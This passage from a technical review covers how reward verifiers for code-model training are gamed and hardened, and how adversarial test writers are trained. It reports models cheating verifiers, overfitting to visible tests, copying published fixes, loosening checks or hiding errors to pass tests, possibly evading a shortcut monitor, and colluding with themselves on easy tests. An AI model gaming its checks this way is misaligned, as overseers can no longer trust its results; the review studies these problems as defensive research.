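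The follow-up paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), moves the grading into a separate environment before the loop starts and copies over only the files that the task asks for. Each repair must then pass a review, and the repaired verifier must accept a collection of known honest solutions and a fresh honest attempt. The aim is weak-to-strong hardening, in which today's weaker models prepare verifiers for stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired the verifiers for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and three stronger models attacked them. These are the success rates per attempt for one attacker, Claude Opus 5.

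| Attempt by Claude Opus 5 | Original | Grading separated | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheats using published weaknesses | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheats after reading the verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solves the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separating the grading provided much of the protection against the first two kinds of attack but almost none against an attacker that could read the verifier. That attacker still succeeded in most attempts after the full loop. On the other two sets of tasks, its success rates after hardening were 81% and 74%.

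A model in training doesn't normally see the verifier, so the first row is closest to its situation, although the model gets far more than a few attempts. If each attempt had an independent 12.1% chance of success on every task, 32% of tasks would have at least one success in three attempts. The actual figure was 17.6%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of tasks. On those tasks, the model could quickly find the flaw and be reinforced for exploiting it.

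Repeating the cycle of attack and repair lowered the attacker's success rate. When Zeng and colleagues collected attacks on the separated version and repaired it once, with checks to protect honest solutions, the attacker that could read the verifier still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts. With the full loop, the rate was 76.8% after two rounds and 63.1% after fifteen. They haven't yet trained a model on the hardened verifiers, so the effect on what a model learns is unknown.

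### Screening during training

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) had an automated reviewer read the full record of its agents' work on repository tasks during training. The reviewer found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of runs. These runs passed less often than average (51.6% against 60.0%), perhaps because agents resort to overfitting on tasks they can't solve. About a quarter of all rewarded runs therefore showed overfitting, though some of their patches may have been correct.

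Finding an existing solution was the more successful shortcut. Only 4.3% of runs did so, but 72.3% of these passed. A correct patch copied from elsewhere passes any valid test, so stronger tests can't discourage copying.

The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that lowers the reward when a run matches any of a list of suspicious patterns, and updated the list as new shortcuts appeared. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the monitored model would have looked worse on an ordinary leaderboard. The team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the results, so a model that had learned to avoid detection would also appear clean in these figures.

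In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2026) put more effort into screening beforehand. For each coding task, an auditing agent read four attempts and compared its own judgement with the reward. The tests might be too weak if the agent thought a passing patch was wrong, or too strict if it thought a failing patch was right. The team also removed traces of the solutions from the environments and cut off network access to published fixes. A hacking agent then searched for remaining weaknesses, and the team repeated the cleaning until the agent found none in any environment.

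Xiaomi continued to audit runs during training and set the reward to zero for confirmed cheating, which stayed below 2% of runs. Each training step had about 25,000 runs, so up to 500 could have been confirmed as cheating in a step, plus any that the auditors missed. In a separate comparison, models trained without the additional grader increasingly wrote code that hid errors or loosened checks to get past the tests.

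### Does every fixed verifier wear out?

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a model's ability grows, and that verifiers must keep changing with the models they grade. It cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves correctly. The theorem doesn't prove the team's conclusion, because a reward suite only has to reject the wrong programs that a model actually writes for one problem.

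The experiments are better evidence for the claim. In the Qwen Team's unmonitored run, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of clean passes fell sharply. In the experiment by Helff and colleagues, the gap opened only halfway through. Olmo 3.1, which had more RLVR training than Olmo 3, used shortcuts that the earlier 32-billion-parameter model did not. In each case, the model learned to exploit a verifier that had not changed.

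But these results concern the amount of training against a verifier, not the model's ability. GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than the weaker GPT-5-nano, and Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less often than its weaker ones. The researchers caution that cheating may have moved to harder tasks. Greater ability can also make a fixed suite more reliable, because precision rises with the share of correct programs. The gain disappears if the lab moves on to harder problems, or if training teaches the model to write incorrect programs that the suite accepts.

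The claim is therefore most convincing for agents in open environments, where a model can keep finding new ways to influence the grading or look up a solution. It is weaker for contest problems with a sound checker and an isolated program, because the remaining errors are mostly wrong programs that a better test input could expose. Even there, a lab would need to remeasure the false positive rate as the model's programs change.

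## Training a test writer and a program writer against each other

A lab that expects its model's mistakes to change during training could change the tests too. Several research groups do this by training a test writer alongside the program writer. The program writer learns to pass tests, and the test writer learns to write tests that the current programs fail. In the toy problem, once the programs no longer initialize both maxima to zero, another all-negative list won't expose a mistake, so the test writer gets more reward for finding a different one.

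The hard part is scoring tests automatically. If a test were rewarded for each program that fails it, tests with wrong expected outputs would score highest, because nearly every program fails them. Rewarding tests that correct programs pass would favor the easiest tests.

### CURE's reward for a test

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives a score that avoids both problems. In its system, CURE, the same model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each of about 4,500 contest problems. Each test has an input and an expected output, and the system runs every program on every test.

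The derivation starts from a common use of tests, which is to pick the program that passes the most of them. It needs three probabilities:

- p_u: a generated test is correct.
- p_01: a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00: a wrong program passes an incorrect test.

A correct program is assumed to pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one, so it passes a randomly chosen test with probability p_u. A wrong program passes with probability p_u × p_01 + (1 − p_u) × p_00. The difference is the correct program's average lead per test:

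μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

The first term is the chance that a test is correct and catches the wrong program. The second is the chance that a test is incorrect and the wrong program passes it, earning a point that the correct program misses. If μ is positive, the probability that the correct program scores higher approaches 1 as the number of tests m grows, and is at least roughly 1 − e^(−μ²m/8).

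If all the correct programs pass a test, CURE sets the test's reward to the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass. Here is an invented example for the toy problem, with two correct programs and three wrong ones. The simple reward is 1 if all correct programs pass and 0 otherwise.

| Test and expected output | Both correct programs | Starts both maxima at zero | Skips the last element | Prints one position twice if the two largest are equal | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
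|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5, 9, 1 gives "1 2" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 | 0 |
| B: −5, −2, −9 gives "1 2" | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| C: −9, −4, −1 gives "2 3" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 | 2 |
| D: 2, 4, 9 gives "1 2" (incorrect) | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | 0 | −1 |
| E: 5, 9, 1 gives "1 3" (incorrect) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 | 0 |

Three of the five tests are correct, so p_u is 0.6. Wrong programs fail correct tests in three of nine cases and pass incorrect tests in one of six, so μ = 0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.13. The five CURE rewards add up to 2. Dividing that by the 15 pairs of a test and a wrong program also gives 0.13, so raising the rewards raises μ.

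The simple reward gives A, B and C the same score. An ordinary list such as A is the easiest kind of test to get right, so a model can earn the simple reward most reliably by writing more tests like it. Under CURE's reward, A scores below the group's average of 0.4, so training makes such tests less likely.

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 100 steps with each reward. With the simple reward, p_01 was 42.2% and p_00 was 14.7%. CURE's reward reduced these to 36.5% and 9.1%, though a wrong program still passed a correct test more than a third of the time.

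The score is a limited guide to building reward suites. Test E gets the same zero as test A, because a test that every program fails doesn't affect which program comes first. But in an all-or-nothing suite, E would deny the reward to both correct programs. After full training, 86.0% of the 14B model's tests on CodeContests problems were correct, up from 43.8%. If errors were independent, only about 9% of suites with 16 such tests would contain no incorrect tests.

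The result about μ also describes an average over wrong programs. The program in the last column passes all three correct tests, so for that program p_01 is 1 and μ cannot be positive. Adding more tests like these would never catch it, but one test using a list with a tie for the largest value would.

CURE might even discourage that test. It needs no reference solution, but it labels a program correct if the program passes all the tests that came with the problem. If those tests contain no ties, the last program counts as correct. That program would then fail a new test with the list 7, 7, 1 and the right answer "1 2", while the two remaining wrong programs would pass it. The test's reward would therefore be −2, lower than any in the table.

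CURE rewards the program writer for the number of existing tests its program passes. The generated tests don't count toward this reward, so they can't fill gaps in the existing tests during the main training run. In a separate experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 14B model with rewards based on tests from a 4B test writer that had already been trained. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from the existing tests. But the test writer was no longer learning, so it did not adapt to the programs.

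### Whether one model would collude with itself

A test writer that can read a program can target its specific mistakes. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that giving it this access is unsafe when the same model writes both the programs and the tests. The model could write trivial tests for its own programs, and the reward for passing them would offset the penalty for weak testing.

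A model that maximised the sum of Code-A1's program and test rewards would write easy tests. In the simplest case, the program's reward is P, the share of tests it passes, and the test suite's reward is (V + 1 − P) / 2, where V is the share of its tests that are valid. The sum is (1 + V + P) / 2. If all the tests are valid, this is 1.0 when the program fails them all and 1.5 when it passes them all.

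It is less clear whether training would produce this collusion. GRPO compares each test suite with other suites written for the same program, so a harder valid suite still gets the higher advantage. Collusion requires the program's reward to influence how the model writes tests, for instance through the parameters that both roles share. Wang, Yan and colleagues did not measure whether collusion occurs. Their single-model baseline never shows the test writer any code, in order to prevent collusion, so the claim that it would occur rests on argument.

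Code-A1 instead trains two copies of a model with opposing rewards. The program writer produces eight programs per question. For each program, the test writer reads the question and the code and produces eight suites of five tests, or 320 tests per question. The system runs each test on a reference solution and discards tests that crash the reference or repeat another test. If a test's expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference's output and keeps the test, but counts the test as invalid when scoring the test writer.

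The system also stores tests that earlier programs failed, in what the researchers call a Mistake Book, and removes them as later programs pass. Once a question has such tests, a suite's reward is the average of its validity and its difficulty:

difficulty = (P_old − P_new + 1) / 2

where P_old and P_new are the shares of stored and new tests that the program passes. Suppose a program passes 60% of the stored tests.

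| New suite | Validity | Share passed by the program | Difficulty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, all answers right | 1.0 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Hard, one wrong answer in five | 0.8 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Trivial, all answers right | 1.0 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Hard, two wrong answers in five | 0.6 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.60 |

With one mistake, the hard suite still ranks above the trivial one, but with two it doesn't. When the researchers gave all the weight to validity, the test writer ended up writing trivial tests. When they gave all the weight to difficulty, training became unstable and produced a worse test writer than equal weights did.

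The validity check only confirms that the reference solution runs on an input, so inputs that the problem statement forbids can pass. A fixed pipeline produces such inputs by accident, but a test writer trained this way could learn to produce them, because it earns a reward whenever a correct program's output differs from the reference solution's.

### Code-A1 against fixed tests

Wang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on 9,688 questions from KodCode. They compared Code-A1 with ordinary training on the dataset's own tests and with the single model that writes tests without seeing the code. The scores are averages over HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, a benchmark of more practical Python tasks.

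| Model size | Before training | Dataset's tests | Single model, both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3B | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7B | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 beats the dataset's tests at every size, but only by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Without repeated training runs, chance is hard to rule out for gaps this small. The researchers call the dataset's tests human-annotated, but KodCode's paper describes the dataset as synthetic, so models may have written many of the tests. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how Code-A1 would do against carefully built human tests.

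The dataset's tests can miss bugs. One problem is to find all the distinct triplets in a list that add up to a target. A program passed all eight of the dataset's tests for this problem even though it failed to skip repeated values. Given the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a target of zero, it reports −2, 1, 1 more than once. The untrained test writer had tried a list of four zeros, which doesn't expose the bug. After training, it wrote several lists with enough repetition to expose it.

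Access to the code seems to matter more than having two models. When the researchers kept two models but hid the program from the test writer, the 1.5B score fell from 56.95% to 55.00%, slightly below the single model's. Removing the Mistake Book instead lowered the score from 56.95% to 55.78%.

In the most informative comparison, the researchers had the trained 1.5B test writer produce a fixed suite of tests for each question, then trained a fresh model on them. That model scored 56.75%, 0.52 points above training on the dataset's tests. Code-A1's lead over the dataset's tests was 0.72 points, so adapting the tests to the current programs adds at most 0.2 points, and part of that could be noise. A supervised test writer, trained only to imitate the dataset's tests, gave 56.22%, about the same as the dataset's tests themselves. Adversarial training therefore seems useful mainly for producing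 a good test writer, whose tests a lab can then store and check like any others.

The test writers also still depend on the reference, because even the trained 7B model got the expected output right in only about 37% of its tests.

### Three other ways to train the test writer

UTRL also trains two opposing models (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025, *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*). *ACE* uses a single model and drops expected outputs (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026). *MIST-RL* trains only a test writer (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

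| System | What supplies the truth | What stops invalid tests | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Existing tests | No positive reward if a program labelled correct fails | Test accuracy, program accuracy, choosing among programs |
| Code-A1 | Reference solution | The reference corrects outputs, and crashing tests are dropped | Program accuracy, test accuracy, mutation score |
| UTRL | Reference solution | The reference solution | Test quality, program accuracy |
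| ACE | Existing tests, plus crashes and timeouts | Inputs that every program fails are dropped | Program accuracy |
| MIST-RL | Reference solution | A penalty, after which the suite ends | Mutants killed, suite length, choosing among programs |

UTRL rewards its test writer for telling correct programs from faulty ones that the program writer produces. It needs a solution to each question but no existing tests. The researchers report on the paper's project page (2026) that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way writes better tests than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, both much older than today's leading models. The program writer trained alongside it matched one trained on ground-truth tests, so the adaptive tests are useful where ground-truth tests don't exist, but they didn't improve on fixed ones.

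ACE's test writer produces only inputs. For each problem, the system runs 16 programs on 16 inputs and records whether each program finishes or fails by crashing or running too long. Inputs that make some programs fail but not others become examples to imitate, and inputs on which every program finishes become examples to avoid. The system drops inputs that make every program fail, because they are probably illegal.

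This needs no expected outputs, but it can't catch a program that finishes with a wrong answer. In the toy problem, a large input would catch the program that compares every pair, but no input would catch the one that skips the last element. The system is also supposed to discard inputs that break the problem's rules, but its filter is imperfect. If a one-element list gets through, some correct programs may crash on it and others may not, and the list would then become an example to imitate. This is a serious risk, because Liang and colleagues found that inputs on which accepted programs disagree are usually invalid.

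ACE relies on each problem's existing tests to catch ordinary wrong answers. A program can enter the training data if it passes at least 80% of these tests and survives at least 30% of the new inputs, and the system keeps at most two of the 16 programs. A program that fails one existing test in five may therefore be used as an example of a correct answer. Huang, Yu and Wei also acknowledge that a program can exploit a loophole by catching its own errors and carrying on, so that it never crashes, no matter what it prints.

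ACE raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 41.7% to 46.7% on CodeContests and from 32.4% to 37.5% on LiveCodeBench. In an ablation, replacing the adversarial inputs with inputs from a randomly prompted generator lowered the CodeContests score from 34.8% to 30.7%, which suggests that the adversarial inputs matter. But the full system scored 46.7% in the main results with the same model after the same five rounds, and the ablation's 34.8% is below the untrained model's 41.7%. Huang, Yu and Wei do not explain the difference, so the ablation is weak evidence.

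MIST-RL discourages repetition by rewarding a test only for mutants that all the earlier tests in its suite missed. In the CURE example, test C catches two wrong programs and test B catches one of the same two. If B comes first, both tests earn a reward. If C comes first, B catches nothing new and gets a penalty, which grows as the suite gets longer.

One example in MIST-RL is a function that checks whether rotating a list can sort it. A mutant of this function skips rotations by exactly one position. CodeRM-8B, an earlier test writer, wrote longer lists that the mutant still handled correctly, while MIST-RL wrote the list [2, 1], which exposes the bug.

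Zhu and colleagues trained MIST-RL starting from CodeRM-8B, so comparing the two models shows what the training added. On HumanEval+, the share of mutants killed rose from 45.5% to 74.0%, while the average suite shrank from 7.6 to 6.1 tests. The benefit for choosing correct programs was much smaller. With ten candidates per task, MIST-RL's tests led to a correct choice on 48.8% of tasks, compared with 45.7% for CodeRM-8B, a difference of five tasks. With 20 candidates, the difference was two tasks. Tests that kill many more mutants made by fixed rules may therefore be only slightly better at catching the mistakes that models make.

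### Whether adaptive tests accept fewer wrong programs

All of these systems need an outside check on correctness. Code-A1, UTRL and MIST-RL need reference solutions, while CURE and ACE need existing tests. *ATGen* (2025) uses a reference solution to confirm expected outputs and human-written tests to confirm that its adversarial programs are wrong. In their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) also note that CURE and UTRL depend on outside checks, and warn that agreement between a test writer and a program writer can preserve a misunderstanding they share.

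Adaptation therefore cannot yet replace the reference solutions and checks that fixed suites need, but it might produce a stricter suite from them. Testing this would require running adaptive tests and a strong fixed suite on the same independently labeled programs, then counting the wrong programs each accepts and the correct ones each rejects.

None of the results above does this. CURE's lower p_01 comes from comparing two trained test writers. MIST-RL's mutants don't change in response to its tests. Code-A1, UTRL and ACE report how well the trained models write programs, which depends on much more than the share of wrong programs the tests accept. The fixed tests in Code-A1's comparison came from the dataset or a test writer, not from suites strengthened against known wrong programs, like those Shi and colleagues built.

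Liang and colleagues recommend freezing the test writer after training and trying it on new problems, with wrong programs from independent sources and other model families. They also recommend comparing it with a test writer trained on a fixed pool of wrong programs of the same size, and with one whose pool is periodically refreshed. Without these comparisons, it is hard to tell whether an improvement comes from training the two models against each other or from seeing more wrong programs.

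## Whether stronger tests produce better models

A suite that rejects more wrong programs is a more accurate reward, but a model trained on it won't necessarily write better programs. Rewarding the wrong programs might have done little harm to training, and the new tests might reject correct programs too. Training experiments so far have had conflicting results.

### What hardening does to the update

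Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem and the suite accepts four of them, one correct and three wrong. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each accepted program an advantage of +1 and each rejected one −1. Three quarters of the positive advantage goes to wrong programs. If added tests reject the three wrong programs, the mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.33.

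| Programs | Advantage, weak suite | Advantage, hardened suite |
|---|---|---|
| One correct program | +1 | +2.65 |
| Three wrong programs that only the new tests reject | +1 | −0.38 |
| Four wrong programs that both suites reject | −1 | −0.38 |

Even under the weak suite, the seven wrong programs have an average advantage of −0.14, so training still favours the correct program over a typical wrong one. But it can't favour the correct program over the three wrong programs that the suite accepts.

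In an idealised case, training would raise the probability of every accepted program by the same factor until the rejected ones disappeared. The model, which at first solves this problem one time in eight, would then solve it one time in four if trained with the weak suite and every time if trained with the hardened suite. So a weak suite can improve a model while limiting how good it gets. Real training differs from this case because an update on one problem also changes the programs the model writes for others.

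Hardening can also remove the signal altogether, if one of the new tests has a wrong expected output and the correct program fails too.

### Results on contest problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own HardTests suites. They compared the two trained models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. In the table, pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

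| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The pass@10 gap is about eight problems, and the pass@1 gap is two or three. For each suite, He and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint with the highest validation reward in the first 100 steps, and they report no runs with other random seeds.

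Another of their experiments suggests how much chance affects scores on these 105 problems. They fine-tuned the same model on 4,989 of its own solutions, one per problem. Pass@1 was 36.0% after training on solutions that HardTests had accepted, 34.0% after training on rejected solutions, and 32.8% after training on a random mixture. The mixture should have scored between the other two, so a difference of a point or two may mean little. The pass@10 scores were in the expected order, at 60.0% for accepted solutions, 57.1% for the mixture and 54.9% for rejected solutions.

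The comparison with TACO also changes two things at once. TACO's tests accept more wrong programs from small models than HardTests' do, and they reject far more correct ones. Some of HardTests' advantage may come from rewarding correct programs that TACO's tests reject.

The training experiment by Wang and colleagues with CodeContests+ has the same problem. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on examples of reasoning and then trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. One run used the original CodeContests tests, and the other used the CodeContests+ tests on the same problems. The run with the CodeContests+ tests had higher accuracy on LiveCodeBench, scoring 96.5% versus 95.8% on easy problems, 81.2% versus 78.6% on medium ones and 34.0% versus 32.9% on hard ones. Each score averages 15 attempts per problem, which reduces chance variation in the answers but not between training runs, and they don't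 report repeated runs.

The training set included only problems on which the new tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. Many of the original suites rejected nearly every correct program, so the improvement may come mainly from repairing broken suites.

Fu and colleagues also report better models after training with their Klear-CodeTest suites, especially on medium and hard problems, and more stable training.

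### RobustTests and its graded reward

Zhang and colleagues, who built RobustTests, ran the largest comparison of test suites. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on about 3,300 problems, using roughly 40 tests per problem from each method. All runs in the table except the last used a pass-or-fail reward.

| Tests used for training | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a model | 65.8% | 35.4% |
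| HardTests method | 65.3% | 35.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 65.4% | 35.6% |
| CodeContests-O | 66.2% | 36.4% |
| RobustTests | 67.8% | 38.5% |
| RobustTests, graded reward | 68.4% | 38.5% |

The paper's headline gain of three points is the difference between the last row and CodeContests+, so it includes the effect of changing the reward. The tests alone account for 2.4 points.

The results in the first four rows are surprisingly similar. Suites built with the HardTests method did no better than tests that a model wrote directly, even though He and colleagues had found that generators and hacking inputs were much better at catching wrong programs. This may be because Zhang and colleagues kept only problems on which the untrained model passed between 20% and 90% of its attempts. When many of a model's programs are correct, even a moderately strict suite has high precision.

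Selecting from existing tests was enough to produce much of RobustTests' gain. Choosing 40 varied tests from the CodeContests+ suites raised the LiveCodeBench score from 65.4% to 66.9%. Adding new tests without this selection step raised it to 66.8%, and doing both raised it to 67.8%.

Removing invalid tests was just as important. Without the validator, which rejected about 30% of the raw tests, the full method scored only 66.0% and lost three quarters of its advantage over CodeContests+.

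The graded reward is meant to limit the damage from faulty tests that remain. A program earns 1.1 if it passes every test and −0.1 if it passes none. Otherwise it earns one tenth of the fraction of tests it passes, so passing 39 of 40 tests earns 0.0975 and passing 20 earns 0.05.

These partial rewards are small, but GRPO can magnify them because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a correct program fails one faulty test out of 40 and the other seven programs in its group each pass 20. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight advantages are zero. With the graded reward, the correct program gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, exactly as if it had passed every test. If one of the other seven passes all 40 tests instead, that program gets +2.64 and the correct program gets −0.26.

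The graded reward therefore matters most when no program passes every test. It can give credit to a correct program that fails a faulty test, but it gives the same credit to a wrong program that passes 39 of 40 tests. On hard problems, most programs that fail only a few tests are probably wrong, so the graded reward could do more harm than good.

The graded reward raised LiveCodeBench scores by 0.9 points with the CodeContests+ tests, 0.6 with RobustTests and 1.2 with RobustTests minus the validator. The gain was largest for the test set with the most invalid tests, as one would expect if the reward compensates for false negatives. But the gains differ by only a few tenths of a point, and Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs or how they chose checkpoints.

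They also propose a measure to predict which suite will train the best model. It is higher when a suite's tests differ more in which faulty programs they catch. RobustTests scored highest on it and also produced the best model. This is weak evidence for the measure, because the comparison covers only a handful of suites and RobustTests selects its tests for this variety.

### A preregistered comparison on MBPP

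In a separate study, Zhang fixed the main comparisons before training and repeated each run with five random seeds. The study used MBPP, the set of short Python exercises that EvalPlus had extended. Zhang trained one version of each model on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task.

Zhang used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B as the main model and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each run lasted 400 GRPO steps on 250 training tasks. Zhang then tested the models on 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval tasks, always using the extra tests.

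The original tests gave the main model 8.37 points more reward during training, but on new tasks it scored only 0.20 points lower than the model trained on the extra tests (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided beforehand to treat a drop of less than 1.5 points as acceptable, and the upper bound is well below that.

That margin is large relative to the improvement from training. Both versions of the model improved by only about 2 points over the untrained one, averaged over all the test tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that improvement. The result rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but it doesn't show that the weak suite was harmless.

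The runs were also small. Judging from the published counts, each used 6,400 programs in 800 groups of eight, so each training task came up only about three times. Training therefore had few chances to reinforce a wrong program that the suite always accepts.

### What the extra reward paid for

About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the extra tests. Zhang calls these false positives, but many were acceptable programs that the extra tests rejected by mistake. Two trial checks before training had shown how hard it is to tell wrong programs from acceptable ones. In one, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on defects in the tests, and in the other, the evidence overturned the "wrong" label for 6 of 20 programs.

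Zhang therefore reviewed all 2,821 disputed programs from the main model under written rules, with one person making all the final rulings. Of these programs, 1,342 (47.6%) were clearly wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because an extra test had a wrong answer or an illegal input, expected an unstated output convention, or ran into a resource limit. The share of wrong programs was 68.8% under an early version of the rules and fell as Zhang identified more defective tests.

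The original suite gave roughly 7% of its rewards to clearly wrong programs. Switching to the extra tests removed those rewards but also denied reward to a similar number of acceptable programs. A hardened suite with fewer faulty tests might have helped more.

It was easy to predict which tasks would produce false rewards. Before training, Zhang had each model write 16 programs per task and calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. In the main model, the rank correlation between this share and the share of disputed rewards during training was 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty.

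| Measurement | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the audit and disputed rewards | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Gap in disputed share between tasks flagged as leaky and other tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Disputed programs confirmed wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Lead of the extra tests on leaky held-out tasks | +1.6 points | −1.4 points | Positive but uncertain |

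Llama's 62.8% is the least reliable of the three shares because its review was less thorough and some of the extracted code wasn't valid Python.

About half of the disputed programs came from 18 of the 250 tasks, so a lab could fix much of the problem by repairing a few test suites. But the programs written during training revealed gaps in the tests for another 74 tasks, which an audit of 16 programs had marked clean.

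The last row of the table covers whether the damage appears on held-out tasks whose own tests are weak. It seemed to for the main model, where the extra tests had a 1.6-point lead on 47 such tasks and almost none on the other 81. This is weak evidence either way, because Zhang made the comparison after seeing the data, five tasks supplied 60% of the difference, and DeepSeek showed the opposite.

### Whether the models learned to exploit the gaps

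If training had taught the models to exploit weak tests, the disputed share of rewards should have risen. For the main model, it went from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a change within the margin of error. It stayed flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

Zhang then preregistered a longer test with DeepSeek and Llama, using three new seeds and 800 steps. Neither model showed growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly convincing because the test could reliably detect a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run. Both models kept getting better at writing correct programs, so stalled training doesn't explain the flat share. However, each task still came up only about six times per run.

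The untrained models already made the same mistakes as the trained ones. Zhang examined 11 groups of recurring errors. In 9 of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' disputed programs as after training. In the largest group, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on a single exploit. A search for typical signs of deliberate cheating found none.

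Training still had opportunities to reinforce wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was disputed, and these programs received all the positive advantage. Among groups with mixed rewards, only 14.9% contained a genuine solution on tasks where the audit found that every accepted program failed the extra tests, compared with 98.8% on clean tasks.

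A pass-or-fail reward gives the model no information about which of its accepted programs are wrong. Zhang checked whether the trained models had learned to distinguish them anyway, by comparing the probabilities they gave to correct and wrong accepted programs. The gap was almost the same as in the untrained models and too small to identify the wrong programs.

Other models could often tell correct programs from wrong ones just by reading the code. GPT-5.6 ranked a correct program above a confirmed wrong one about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about 89% to 90% of the time. On wrong programs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written itself, its rate was only 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that a reviewer that can spot a small model's errors may do much worse on a stronger model's. It doesn't show that a model is especially bad at spotting its own mistakes, because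 the two sets of programs differ.

### Random noise and persistent errors

Theory offers one reason to expect little damage from a moderately weak suite. Rad and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhang summarises, describe a noisy verifier by

J = TPR − FPR

where FPR is the false positive rate. J is the same quantity as the factor 1 − f − g in the first section, which was 0.75 for the suite there. In their theory, wrong answers die out during training if J is positive and spread if it is negative.

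The reason is easy to see by subtracting the mean reward. If a share p of the programs is correct, the mean is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, and the average lead over it is

- (1 − p) × J for correct programs
- −p × J for wrong programs

If J is positive, correct programs are above the mean and wrong ones are below it. If J is zero, the reward favours neither, and if J is negative, it favours the wrong programs.

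This also explains how training can work when most rewards go to wrong programs. If 5% of programs are correct and J is 0.75, only 24% of the accepted programs are correct, because there are so many wrong programs that even the small share accepted outnumbers the correct ones. But most wrong programs still fail, so a correct program's reward is on average 0.71 above the mean, while a wrong program's is 0.04 below it.

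However, the formula treats all wrong programs alike, and a wrong program that passes a test suite once will pass it every time. For that program alone, J is zero if the suite accepts every correct program, and −0.10 if it rejects 10% of correct programs. A suite can therefore have a J well above zero overall and still fail to discourage particular mistakes.

Experiments with random noise have the same limitation. Plesner and colleagues (2026) flipped verdicts at random, choosing new ones to flip on each pass through the data, and found little damage when up to 15% of verdicts were wrong. They caution that real verifiers have "asymmetric errors and persistent biases".

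Egashira and colleagues did use persistent errors, and their training runs ranged from plateauing at a lower level to collapsing completely. The pattern of errors mattered more than the overall error rate. But they introduced the errors deliberately, and some of the errors rewarded the same easy trick on every question, such as including the word "python" in the answer.

Zhang's experiment shows that persistent errors in a real test suite don't always do noticeable harm. One possible reason is that the gaps in MBPP's tests have little in common. If one task lacks a test for an empty list and another lacks a test for a repeated value, the model isn't rewarded for a single habit that it could carry over to new tasks.

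A clear improvement after training doesn't prove that the verifier is good. Shao and colleagues (2025) got large gains on a mathematics benchmark with random rewards, as a side effect of how GRPO limits its updates. To measure what better tests contribute, a study has to compare two test suites under otherwise identical training.

### Why the results differ

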